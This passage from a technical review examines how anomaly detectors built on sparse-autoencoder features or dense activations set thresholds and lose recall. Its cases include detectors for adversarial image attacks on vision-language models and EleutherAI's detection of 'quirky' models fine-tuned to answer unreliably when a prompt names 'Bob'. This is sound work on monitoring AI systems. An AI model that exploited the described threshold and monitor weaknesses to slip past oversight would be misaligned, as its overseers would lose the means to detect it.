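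The three-layer versions of SAEgis and the dense baseline performed about equally well when the dataset stayed the same. On a new dataset, the dense baseline's precision fell to about 70%, while SAEgis's stayed above 90%. With a new attack, both detectors lost more than half their recall if they used only the layer that passes visual information to the language model. SAEgis reached 90.5% recall using only an early vision layer, probably because different attacks leave similar fine textures in an image.

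The paper claims that its threshold flags at most a share α of clean images. This holds for the 100 images used to set the threshold, but is not guaranteed for new ones. With the corrected rank of 99, the average FPR is 2%, but about 40% of thresholds have an FPR above 2%, and 9% have an FPR above 4%. The paper does not mention this correction. If it simply uses the 98th score, the average FPR is 3.0%, and 95% of thresholds have an FPR between 0.6% and 7.0%.

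A test on 100 clean images cannot establish the threshold's true false-positive rate either, because the test adds its own chance variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that a rate measured this way follows a Beta-binomial distribution, and Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution assuming only exchangeability. With a threshold at rank 99 of 100, a test on 100 new clean images produces between 0 and 7 false alarms about 98% of the time.

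The published precision and recall give the number of false alarms. For example, 97 detected attacks at 88.1% precision imply 110 alarms, of which 13 were false. In the nine tests without a change of dataset or attack, three-layer SAEgis flagged 0 to 5 of the 100 clean images per test, an average of 2.2%. This is consistent with the target, but also with a true FPR of 1% or 3%, especially because the nine tests share only three sets of clean images.

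### When normal data change after calibration

The results on new datasets are a different matter, because the clean images there come from another distribution and exchangeability fails. These are the numbers of clean images, out of 100, that three-layer SAEgis flagged in each test:

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Features chosen with SSA-CWA | With M-Attack | With FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
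| NIPS17 | Medical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 2 | 10 | 16 |

If the images were exchangeable, fewer than 1% of tests would produce ten or more false alarms, but five of the twelve tests do. The average FPR is 7.8%, almost four times the target. Average precision is still high, at 93.1%, because half the test images are attacked. If attacks were rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones at the same FPR.

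The change can raise or lower scores. When the one-layer version moved from LLaVA to medical images, features chosen with SSA-CWA became more active on clean images, and the detector flagged 41 of them. Features chosen with M-Attack became less active, and the detector flagged only one clean image, but recall was 66%. Monitoring false alarms alone would not have revealed the low recall.

The dense baseline did much worse. Its three-layer version flagged 47% of clean images on average after a change of dataset, and its one-layer version flagged all 100 clean LLaVA images in two tests. The 100% recall in those two tests is uninformative, because any detector that flags every image has perfect recall. These figures show that the threshold was wrong for the new dataset, but not whether dense activations still separated clean images from attacked ones. A threshold set on clean images from the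 new dataset would have removed most of the false alarms, but the paper does not report what the recall would then have been.

Much smaller changes matter when the target is low. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas work through a case where the scores are absolute values of a Gaussian variable and later normal inputs have a slightly wider spread. If the spread grows by 10%, the FPR becomes

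2Φ(−*q*/1.1), where *q* = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2)

For several targets, the formula gives:

| Target FPR | FPR after scores spread by 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 3.4% | 1.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 2.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 4 times |

More calibration data from the old distribution will not help, because it only makes the estimate of the outdated threshold more precise. Recalibrating on recent normal inputs fixes this, but someone must check that the inputs are normal. Suppose an operator skips the check and recalibrates on the latest 1,000 inputs with a 1% target. If 20 of them are OOD and have the highest scores, the new threshold will flag only the top 10, and the detector will miss about half of all similar inputs.

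Tracking the share of flagged inputs takes less effort and can show that something has changed. A rise could mean that normal data have drifted or that more OOD inputs are arriving, and the only way to distinguish these is to review the flagged inputs.

Fisher's statistic can combine the p-values of many inputs to test whether all of them are in-distribution. But these p-values share one calibration set, so a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues found that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a target false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. They provide a corrected version of the statistic.

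If the operator knows which kinds of normal data to expect, another option is to calibrate a threshold on each kind separately and use the highest. This keeps the average FPR at or below α for every kind but lowers recall on the kinds that would have allowed a lower threshold.

### Related inputs, reused test data and the wrong unit

Duplicated or closely related inputs make a calibration set look larger than it is. Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which *b* independent sources each supply *m* identical scores. The threshold at rank *r* is then the score of source number ⌈*r*/*m*⌉ in order of score, and its FPR varies as if there were only *b* calibration inputs. For example, if 1,000 calibration images consist of ten near-identical frames from each of 100 videos, rank 981, used for a 2% target, corresponds to the 99th video. The average FPR is still 1.98%, but 95% of thresholds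 have an FPR between 0.2% and 5.4%, as they would with 100 independent images.

Checking the threshold on other frames from the same 100 videos would hide the problem, because those frames would have scores similar to the calibration frames. The measured FPR would be close to 2% even if the detector flagged 5% of frames from new videos. The operator should split the data by source and measure the size of the calibration set in sources. This requires collecting more sources, since extra frames from the old ones add little.

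Test data can also leak into the threshold. Haroush and colleagues point out that the benchmark they used sets each detector's threshold on the normal test images, so the measured FPR is 5% by construction. This compares recall fairly at equal FPR, but it cannot show whether an operator would have found that threshold before seeing the test images.

The SAEgis paper says that thresholds come from separate development images, but PIP's may have come from the test images. The published precision and recall imply that PIP flagged exactly two of the 100 clean images in each of its 27 tests, including those on a new dataset. A threshold set on 100 separate images from the same distribution would produce exactly two false alarms only about 19% of the time. If PIP's thresholds did come from the test images, its FPR could not drift, and its high precision on new datasets provides little information.

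The last mistake is to calibrate on single tokens but raise alarms for whole texts. Every token is another chance of a false alarm, so a 2% FPR per token becomes an 87% FPR per text for texts of 100 independent tokens. To control the rate per text, the operator must calibrate on the pooled score of each text. This shrinks the calibration set: 10,000 tokens from 100 texts give only 100 pooled scores.

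### High AUROC, almost no recall

A correctly set threshold controls false alarms, but the detector may still miss almost every OOD input, even if its AUROC is high. A detector that scores every OOD input above 99.7% of normal inputs but below the other 0.3% has an AUROC of 99.7%, but its recall is zero at any FPR below 0.3%. A second detector scores half the OOD inputs above every normal input and cannot distinguish the other half from normal inputs. Its AUROC is only 75%, but it can catch half the OOD inputs with no false alarms.

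AUROC hides this difference because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of FPR. The range below 0.1% makes up one thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector with no recall there loses at most 0.1 percentage points of AUROC.

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found real cases of this. The detectors they tested have no SAE. They represent a computer's activity as a graph of processes, files and network connections, and give each process an anomaly score. The team set every learned detector's threshold at the highest score of any harmless process in separate validation data, which is the strictest threshold the rank rule can produce. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs:

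| Dataset | Detector | AUROC | F1 at the threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Magic | 99.7% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Trace | Theseus | 96.1% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| Theia | Magic | 97.6% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Theia | Theseus | 99.4% | 25.1% | 0.01% |
| FiveDirections | Magic | 94.3% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Cadets | Velox | 84.0% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

On Trace, Magic ranked almost every attack process above almost every harmless one, but no attack process was above the threshold because enough harmless processes scored higher. Its average precision, which depends heavily on the top of the ranking, was only 0.6%. Velox had the lowest AUROC in the table, but it found a few attack processes on Cadets with 88% precision.

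Velox also shows how much the score depends on whether processes or attacks are counted. At that precision, an F1 of 0.7% means it found about 0.4% of the attack processes. On a measure that credits finding at least one process from each attack, it scored 87%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second measure covers all thresholds, but one good alarm can be enough to start an investigation even if it reveals little of what the attacker did.

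Lowering the threshold slightly can recover much of the lost recall if attack scores lie just below it. On Theia, multiplying Theseus's threshold by 0.6 raised its F1 from 25.1% to 62.3%, while the FPR rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. On Cadets and FiveDirections, lowering the thresholds of Theseus and Velox helped little.

The factor of 0.6 comes from the test data, so an operator could not have known it in advance. But an operator who can tolerate a 0.03% FPR could apply the rank rule with that target from the start. With at least 6,666 harmless validation processes, the threshold would then be below the highest score.

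## Heavy-tailed normal data and its cost in recall

Scores are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more frequent than under a Gaussian. A heavy tail in the scores of normal data does not break the guarantee on the average FPR, but it raises the threshold, so the detector misses OOD inputs that score below it. On Trace, for example, Magic missed every attack process because enough harmless processes had higher scores.

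### Where extreme normal scores come from

Some normal inputs are rare. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, describe industrial plants that spend most of their time in a few steady states and only occasionally start up or shut down. Because the normal data contain few start-ups, a detector can easily mistake one for a fault. Text has the same problem. If an assistant mostly receives English prose, a pasted spreadsheet is normal but unlike nearly everything in the calibration set.

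Features that seldom fire also produce extreme scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test for SAEs, makes feature frequencies follow a power law by default, because concept frequencies in natural data do. Suppose a feature's thresholded value is *h* on a share *q* of normal inputs and zero on the rest. Its mean is *qh* and its standard deviation is *h*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), so when it fires its z-score is

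√((1 − *q*)/*q*).

The height *h* cancels out, so even a weak activation gets a z-score of about 10 if the feature fires on 1% of normal inputs, and about 100 if it fires on 0.01%. Using pre-activations reduces this effect because they also vary while the feature is inactive. If the inactive values have a standard deviation of 1 and the pre-activation rises by 10 on 0.01% of inputs, its z-score is about 10 instead of 100.

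Language models add another source, massive activations, which are values orders of magnitude larger than usual in a few entries of the dense activations at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through several models. In Llama 2 7B, layer 2 adds them and layer 31 of 32 cancels them, so they are present in almost the whole network. The affected entries rise together in nearly fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one entry in the input to a particular block controls them. A token develops massive activations when this entry's value is high enough, or low enough in some models.

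Simon and colleagues distinguish these spikes on individual tokens from entries that are large on every input, which cause dead features. Subtracting a feature's mean cancels a constant shift but not an occasional spike. When an entry spikes, the pre-activation of every feature with even a small weight on it rises or falls sharply. Thousands of pre-activations can therefore become extreme at the same token, even in ordinary text.

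The effect on a text's score depends on where the spikes occur. If every text has a spike at its first token, a detector that takes the maximum over tokens gives all texts nearly the same high score, which hides smaller anomalies. If only a few normal texts contain additional spikes, their scores form a heavy tail.

### One score with a 2% tail

Suppose 98% of normal inputs have standard Gaussian scores. The other 2% are a rare but legitimate group whose scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. OOD scores are Gaussian with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares this case with one in which all normal scores are standard Gaussian:

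| FPR | Threshold without the tail | Recall without the tail | Threshold with the tail | Recall with the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | near 100% | 2.6 | near 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | near 100% | 3.5 | 99% |
| 0.3% | 2.7 | 99.9% | 5.2 | 79% |
| 0.2% | 2.9 | 99.9% | 6.4 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 99.8% | 8.2 | 1% |

The tail barely reduces recall at a 1% FPR but eliminates nearly all of it at 0.1%. At the lower rate, the rare group alone determines the threshold, which must be high enough that only one in twenty of the group's members exceeds it. That puts the threshold well above most OOD scores. The AUROC is 99.8% and does not reflect this loss of recall.

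Leaving the rare group out of the calibration set would lower the threshold to 3.1 and restore the recall. But inputs from that group would still arrive after calibration, and the FPR would be 0.63%, more than six times the target.

The energy score from *At the Edge of Understanding*, the only SAE score with published false-positive rates at several thresholds, has a lighter tail than the mixture in the example. In tests on children's stories, about 0.2% of normal stories scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.5% for the mixture and 0.13% for a Gaussian. The stories were simple and similar to one another, so more varied text could well have a heavier tail.

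### Why rescaling the final score changes nothing

Taking the logarithm of the final score or replacing it with its rank shortens the tail but doesn't change recall at a fixed FPR. If *g* is a strictly increasing function, then *g*(*s*) > *g*(*t*) exactly when *s* > *t*, so the threshold moves with the scores and the detector flags the same inputs as before. Subtracting the median and dividing by the MAD doesn't change recall either, for the same reason.

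Clipping the final score can even do harm, because a cap below the threshold makes the most anomalous inputs indistinguishable from moderately unusual ones.

Recall can improve only if the order of the inputs changes so that some OOD inputs move ahead of the extreme normal ones. A detector can change the order by treating features, tokens or layers differently before pooling them, or by using additional information about the input.

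### Ten heavy-tailed features among 1,000

A detector might flag an input when the highest of 1,000 independent feature scores reaches a threshold. If every score is standard Gaussian, a 1% FPR requires a threshold of about 4.3. The detector then detects 96% of OOD inputs that shift one feature's score by 6.

In the next case, ten of the features follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. It looks much like a Gaussian near the centre, but the probability of exceeding a large value *t* is about 1.1/*t*³. Doubling a large *t* therefore reduces the tail probability only about eightfold, whereas moving from 3 to 6 standard deviations reduces a Gaussian's more than a million-fold.

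These ten features push the common threshold from 4.3 to 10.2. Recall for the shift of 6 in a Gaussian feature falls to 1%, no better than the FPR, even though 99% of the features are unchanged. The table shows what different treatments achieve at a 1% FPR, with the cut-offs in the features' original units:

| Treatment | Cut-off, Gaussian features | Cut-off, heavy-tailed features | Recall if one Gaussian feature shifts by 6 | Recall if one heavy-tailed feature shifts by 12 |
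|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 10.2 | 1% | 92% |
| Divide by standard deviation | 5.9 | 10.2 | 55% | 92% |
| Divide by 1.4826 × MAD | 9.0 | 10.2 | 1% | 92% |
| Same tail probability for every feature | 4.3 | 48 | 96% | 1% |
| Drop the ten features | 4.3 | none | 96% | 1% |
| Give the ten features 90% of the false alarms | 4.8 | 10.6 | 90% | 88% |
| Use the second-highest score | 4.1 | 4.1 | 13% | 13% |

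Empirical p-values or ranks give every feature the same tail probability. This restores recall on the Gaussian features but raises the cut-off on the heavy-tailed ones to about 48. The detector then detects only very large anomalies on those ten features, so for most purposes the effect is the same as dropping them. Ranks also require about 100,000 calibration inputs in this example, because of the floor on empirical p-values.

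Dividing the false alarms unequally works much better here. A Gaussian tail is so thin that cutting the 990 Gaussian features' share to a tenth raises their cut-off only from 4.3 to 4.8. The other nine tenths can go to the ten heavy-tailed features, which keeps their cut-off at 10.6. This division suits the two shifts in the table, but an operator who expects anomalies only in the Gaussian features should still prefer equal shares.

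Apartsin and Aperstein tested a related idea on attacks against industrial plants. Their detector, LatAD, has no SAE. It groups sensors that vary together, converts each group's anomaly score into a tail probability on normal data, and combines the groups with Higher Criticism, a statistic that tests whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. Giving more weight to large and tightly correlated groups raised AUROC on hard-to-detect attacks from 75.3% to 79.6% on WADI, a water-distribution testbed, and from 82.8% to 84.9% on HAI, an industrial control testbed. The weighting made almost no difference on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Apartsin and Aperstein developed it on these three benchmarks and say it needs checking on others.

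### Robust scaling and clipping

Robust scaling does worse in the table than scaling by the ordinary standard deviation, although it seems the natural choice for heavy tails. The MAD is mostly insensitive to the tail. It is only 13% larger for a Student-t feature than for a Gaussian one, so the feature's extreme values remain extreme after scaling. The standard deviation is 73% larger, so dividing by it shrinks those values more.

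As in the earlier example with ten calibration values, the MAD makes a detector more sensitive to moderately unusual values within one feature, but it also produces more extreme scores on normal inputs when the detector takes the maximum over many features. On heavy-tailed features, though, the estimated standard deviation depends strongly on whether the calibration set includes a few very large values.

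Clipping caps each feature's score before pooling, which can help a great deal when the scores are summed. The sum of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of about 32, so a single feature that scores 60 on a normal input shifts the sum by almost two standard deviations. Clipped at 5, the same feature shifts it by only about 0.16 standard deviations. But clipping also limits an anomaly confined to one feature to that same small shift, which makes it hard to detect.

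Clipping can disable a detector that uses the maximum as its score. If the ten Student-t features are clipped at 5 along with all the others, about 7% of normal inputs reach the cap. They get the same score as an OOD input at the cap, so the detector cannot flag any input at the cap without exceeding a 1% FPR.

The right cap also depends on the data. Apartsin and Aperstein clipped WADI's standardised sensor readings at 10 standard deviations because a few channels had physically impossible values. One sensor, for example, had been recalibrated between the normal recording and the test. They left HAI unclipped because its large excursions came from real attacks. An operator who had not seen any attacks would not have had this reason to treat the two plants differently.

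### Averaging or counting several high scores

Requiring at least two features to score high prevents a spike in one feature from flagging a normal input by itself. In the table, using the second-highest score lowers the threshold to 4.1, because two independent features are rarely extreme at once. Recall is 95% if an OOD input shifts two Gaussian features by 6, but only 13% if it shifts one.

Averaging the top few scores gives weaker protection, because a spike of 50 in one feature still adds about 5 to the mean of the top ten. Averaging also dilutes small but real anomalies, and this effect can be severe, as in a gravitational-wave detector.

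*DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) looks for unusual noise in recordings from the two LIGO observatories. It turns each 32-second recording into an image of frequency against time, splits the image into 1,369 patches and takes their dense activations from DINOv2. It scores each patch by its distance from known reference patterns, then averages the 68 highest patch scores to score the recording. The scores of 150,000 normal recordings were strongly non-Gaussian, so Cirfeta set the threshold at their empirical 99th percentile.

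Cirfeta then added artificial disturbances to real recordings, with 100 trials at each strength. These are some of the best recall figures:

| Disturbance | Recall at the 99th-percentile threshold |
|---|---|
| Harmonic comb | over 98% |
| Scattered light | 58% |
| Blip, about 0.1 seconds | 0% |

The blips went undetected even at signal strengths far above those of typical gravitational waves. Each patch spans about 0.86 seconds, so a blip affects only one or two columns of the 37 × 37 grid, and ordinary patches make up much of the average. DANTE's results also depend on how many patches it averages. On the same archive, it retained 34 candidates when averaging eight patches, 140 with 68 and 87 with 272.

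These results come from the paper's first version. Cirfeta later found a preprocessing error that affected 1.6% of the recordings in an audited catalogue, and now presents the original figures as a historical record. The threshold was also never tested on separate normal data, so the true FPR may differ from 1%.

### Dropping unstable features

An operator can remove features whose scores on normal data are erratic, but the detector will then miss any anomaly that appears only in those features. With an SAE, this can mean removing many features.

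*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept only features that were active in at least 15 texts out of two million tokens and usually stayed active when the texts were shortened. The filter removed an average of 35% of features from SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. In Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, it removed 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The paper studied how reliably features respond to their concepts and did not measure the filter's effect on OOD detection.

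Rarity alone is a crude reason to remove a feature, because a feature that almost never fires on normal data may be the one that fires on an OOD input. LatAD tests one of its component scores more directly. It fits the score on the first 80% of the normal recording and applies it to the last 20%. If the score's 95th percentile rises by more than 50%, LatAD switches the score off.

On WADI, the 95th percentile rose more than fivefold, so the score was excluded. Excluding it did not hurt detection, because the score alone had an AUROC of 47.5% on the hard-to-detect attacks, slightly worse than guessing. On HAI, the 95th percentile rose by a factor of 1.17, and including the score raised AUROC from 80.1% to 82.0%. The same test would work on individual SAE features and needs no OOD examples. However, a feature can pass the test and still have a heavy tail if the tail is equally heavy in both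 parts of the data.

### Modelling rare normal groups separately

If the extreme scores come from a recognisable group of normal inputs, the detector can use a separate threshold for that group. In the one-score example, a 0.1% FPR in each group requires a threshold of 3.1 for the common inputs and 15.5 for the rare ones. The detector then has a 99.8% chance of catching an OOD input assigned to the common group, but almost no chance of catching one assigned to the rare group.

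Overall recall therefore depends on the share of OOD inputs that the detector assigns to the rare group. Recall is about 98% if that share is 2%, and about 50% if it is half. The detector must assign inputs using something other than the score, such as the file type or the predicted class. The rare group also needs its own calibration data. A 0.1% false-positive target requires at least 999 rare inputs, which means collecting about 50,000 normal inputs if 2% of them are rare.

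LatAD builds rare groups into the score. It describes normal operation as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where cluster *c* has density *N*ᶜ and makes up a share πᶜ of the normal data. The usual anomaly score for such a mixture is −ln Σ πᶜ*N*ᶜ. One of LatAD's scores instead uses only the closest cluster and ignores how common it is:

−ln maxᶜ *N*ᶜ

The usual score penalises an input at the centre of a cluster that holds 0.1% of the data by ln 1,000, or 6.9, because the cluster is rare. Lying 3.7 standard deviations from the centre in one direction would add the same penalty. The closest-cluster score removes the penalty for rarity, but it does so for faults that resemble a rare normal state as well.

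The measured benefit of the closest-cluster score is unclear. On hard-to-detect attacks, it had an AUROC of 66.5% on WADI, 79.7% on HAI and 92.2% on SWaT, while a weighted mixture with 80 clusters reached 69.4%, 80.2% and 95.2%. The two methods also differ in how finely they divide the data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. AUROC does not measure false alarms on start-ups, which the closest-cluster score was meant to reduce. The paper's F1 figures do not resolve this either, because they use the best threshold for the test data. Apartsin and Aperstein report that some WADI attacks lie within the normal tail, with dips of only 2 to 3 standard deviations on a few sensors. No detector they tested could separate these attacks from normal data at a low false-alarm rate.

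Another way to model rare patterns is to add them to the reference data. DANTE first compared recordings with patterns from an earlier observing run and retained 140 candidates. When it used reference patterns from the same run as the recordings, only 53 candidates still exceeded the threshold, and none of the recordings in one group of 11 similar ones did. Cirfeta warns that this does not prove the recordings were harmless. A persistent instrument fault would also enter the reference data and then look normal.

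Automatic clustering may miss rare patterns. When Cirfeta planted an artificial pattern in 5% of the reference recordings, none of DANTE's 1,216 cluster centres represented it. That is reassuring if the pattern is a fault, but a legitimate pattern could also be left out and keep causing false alarms.

### Fitting the tail with a generalised Pareto distribution

The treatments that assign tail probabilities need to know how likely very large values are, often beyond anything in the calibration set. Extreme value theory offers a formula for this. For many distributions, the amount by which values exceed a high level *u* approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

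P(*S* > *u* + *x*, given *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far values typically go beyond *u*, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. A positive ξ means a heavy tail. For the Student-t features above, ξ is 1/3. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a negative ξ means that no value can exceed *u* − σ/ξ. If a share *p* of normal values lies above *u*, the cut-off for a smaller tail probability α is

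*t* = *u* + (σ/ξ) × ((α/*p*)^(−ξ) − 1).

The formula assumes that *u* lies far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold, and that the values above it are independent draws from one distribution. A lower *u* provides more data but may include values from outside the tail. A mixture of common and rare inputs can make the fit inaccurate if the rare group dominates only beyond the range of the data.

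Extrapolation also needs many exceedances. Suppose an operator has 10,000 calibration values for a Student-t feature and sets *u* at the 99th percentile, which is 4.5, leaving 100 values for the fit. With ξ = 1/3 and σ = 1.5, the cut-off for a tail probability of 0.001% is 45, close to the true 48. But the standard error of ξ is about 0.13. If σ stays the same, the cut-off is 27 when the estimate of ξ is one standard error too low and 82 when it is one standard error too high.

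DANTE fits this distribution in a secondary check that compares patterns from the two observatories. Of the 369,664 similarity values, 36,941 lay above *u* = 0.874. The fit gave ξ = −0.48 and σ = 0.054, with a cut-off of 0.975 for α = 0.1%. Because ξ is negative, this tail is bounded at about 0.988, so the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about heavy tails.

The amount of data is easy to overestimate. The similarity values came from pairing 608 recordings from one observatory with 608 from the other, so each recording appears in hundreds of pairs. Cirfeta puts the effective sample size at about 608, of which only about 61 would lie in the top tenth. Counting tokens can likewise overstate the data behind an SAE detector when many come from the same text, particularly if a few texts supply most of the spikes.

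Fitting each feature's tail can raise recall at a given FPR because it changes how features compare before pooling. Fitting the tail of the final score only gives another estimate of the same threshold, so it cannot raise recall at that FPR. If the rank rule still sets the final threshold, a poor per-feature fit lowers recall but does not raise the average FPR above its target.

### Massive activations in SAEs

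The remedies with the most evidence on actual SAEs address massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. There, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the dense activations.

Their TopK SAEs split this direction among 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the live features. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 such features fired almost exclusively on the first token. In three other models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations represented this direction, leaving almost none for the rest of the token's content. Retraining with a different random seed produced a different set of these features, so each SAE would need its own list of features to drop.

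Delisle and Tan tested several ways of removing the effect:

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Exclude the first token | The direction's share of variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Exclude tokens with very long activation vectors | This removed about 0.8% of tokens and nearly eliminated the distortion of the reconstruction score in published Qwen SAEs |
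| Exclude features aligned with the direction | This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features recurred in another training run |
| Remove the direction before training the SAE | In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% |

Reading a later layer can also help. In Pythia 1.4B, the direction accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. But a detector limited to the final layer would miss shifts that appear mainly in earlier layers.

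These experiments measured reconstruction and reproducibility, not OOD detection. Discarding tokens with massive activations probably loses little information about the text, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that those tokens' activations in Qwen3-4B have almost the same length and direction for every input. But if OOD text triggered massive activations at unusual positions, discarding those tokens would remove useful evidence.

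Some published SAE detectors limit the effect of spikes. SAEgis only counts active features, and Shaheen and Mendelson only list the top ten, so a huge value has no more effect than a moderately large one. Neither study compared its rule with a version that kept the full values to see how heavy tails affect recall. Robust scaling, separate models for rare normal groups and generalised Pareto fits appear to be untested on SAE pre-activations at a fixed FPR.

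A pre-activation detector can remove the dominant direction without retraining the SAE, because the encoder is linear. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the mean of the dense activations, the corrected pre-activation of feature *i* is

*z*ᵢ − (*w*ᵢ · *v*)(*v* · (*x* − μ)).

This corrects every feature, including those that overlap with the direction too slightly for a filter to exclude, but the detector can no longer detect anomalies along *v*. An operator could recover some of them by keeping *v* · (*x* − μ) as an additional score with its own cut-off.

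## Whether sparse features detect more than dense activations

A fair test of SAE features would compare the recall of two detectors that differ only in whether they use dense activations or SAE features. Both would use the same model, layers, normal data and FPR. If they also differed in scoring rule, layers or pooling, those differences could explain a gap in recall.

The scoring rule is the hardest of these to hold fixed. A covariance matrix for 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from most calibration sets, so researchers tend to use a simpler rule for features than for dense activations. A fairer design would try the same few rules on both representations and pick the best for each on separate data. It would also include random directions, as Shin and Kim did for PLUS.

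No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Karmacharya and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour detector on both SAE features and dense activations, but both versions did worse than SAID, which uses another rule. Three studies of language models also compare the two representations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, look for unusual behaviour using normal data alone. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, train classifiers on labelled examples, as do Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*

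| Study | Needs only normal data | Same scoring rule for both | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | yes | no | AUROC |
| Tillman and Mossing | no | yes, but pooling over tokens often differs | AUROC |
| Heindrich and colleagues | no | no, one or a few features against all dense activations | accuracy |
| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | no | no | precision and recall at a 2% target FPR |

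### Alice, Bob and "quirky" language models

Johnston and colleagues worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They wanted to detect when a model reaches its answers in an unusual way, even if the prompt looks ordinary. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named "Bob".
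2. They used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising a single name.
3. They fitted each detector on trusted data, which contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names.
4. They tested it on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector gives the Bob-like prompts higher scores.

The normal test prompts therefore differ from the trusted ones in difficulty and names. In an earlier update on the project, EleutherAI plotted the activations for the population questions at one layer of Mistral and found the hard Alice-like prompts clearly separated from the trusted ones. A threshold set on the trusted data could flag far more normal test prompts than intended. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it compares only the two groups of test prompts.

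The team scored dense activations with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. After thresholding the TopK features, they scored them with a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent, and with a count of active features that had never been active on trusted data.

These are the AUROCs for Llama, with scores combined across layers:

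| Task | Dense, Mahalanobis | Dense, local outlier factor | SAE, independent Mahalanobis | SAE, count of new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Subtraction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Multiplication | 100.0% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Squaring | 100.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | 54.1% | 48.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
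| City populations | 49.1% | 58.1% | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| City hemispheres | 51.7% | 58.3% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 53.2% | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Science questions | 36.5% | 57.2% | 39.3% | 45.5% |
| **Average** | 74.1% | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.7% |

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* likewise reports that both SAE scores performed similarly to the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. After these results, the group gave the project a lower priority.

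The averages include three tasks (hemispheres, inference and science questions) on which Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. Without these tasks, all four averages are between 84.3% and 85.7%.

This is the best available comparison using normal data alone, but it is a weak test of whether SAE features help. Every score is close to perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing elsewhere, so there is no task of intermediate difficulty where a better representation could show an advantage. The layers also differ between the SAE features and the dense activations, because the team had SAE features for only layers 23 and 29. The team trained the SAE on the original Llama, not the fine-tuned versions, so it may have had no features for what fine-tuning added.

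Johnston and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the results of the dense Mahalanobis detector and the new-feature count across tasks and layers. They take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. But a split between very easy and very hard tasks produces a high correlation by itself. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch different inputs, and the correlation does not show whether these two did.

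### What these AUROCs imply for recall

The paper does not report recall at a fixed FPR, but a high AUROC guarantees a minimum. If recall is *r* at an FPR of α, it is no higher than *r* at any lower FPR, so the curve loses an area of at least α(1 − *r*). Rearranging gives

*r* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

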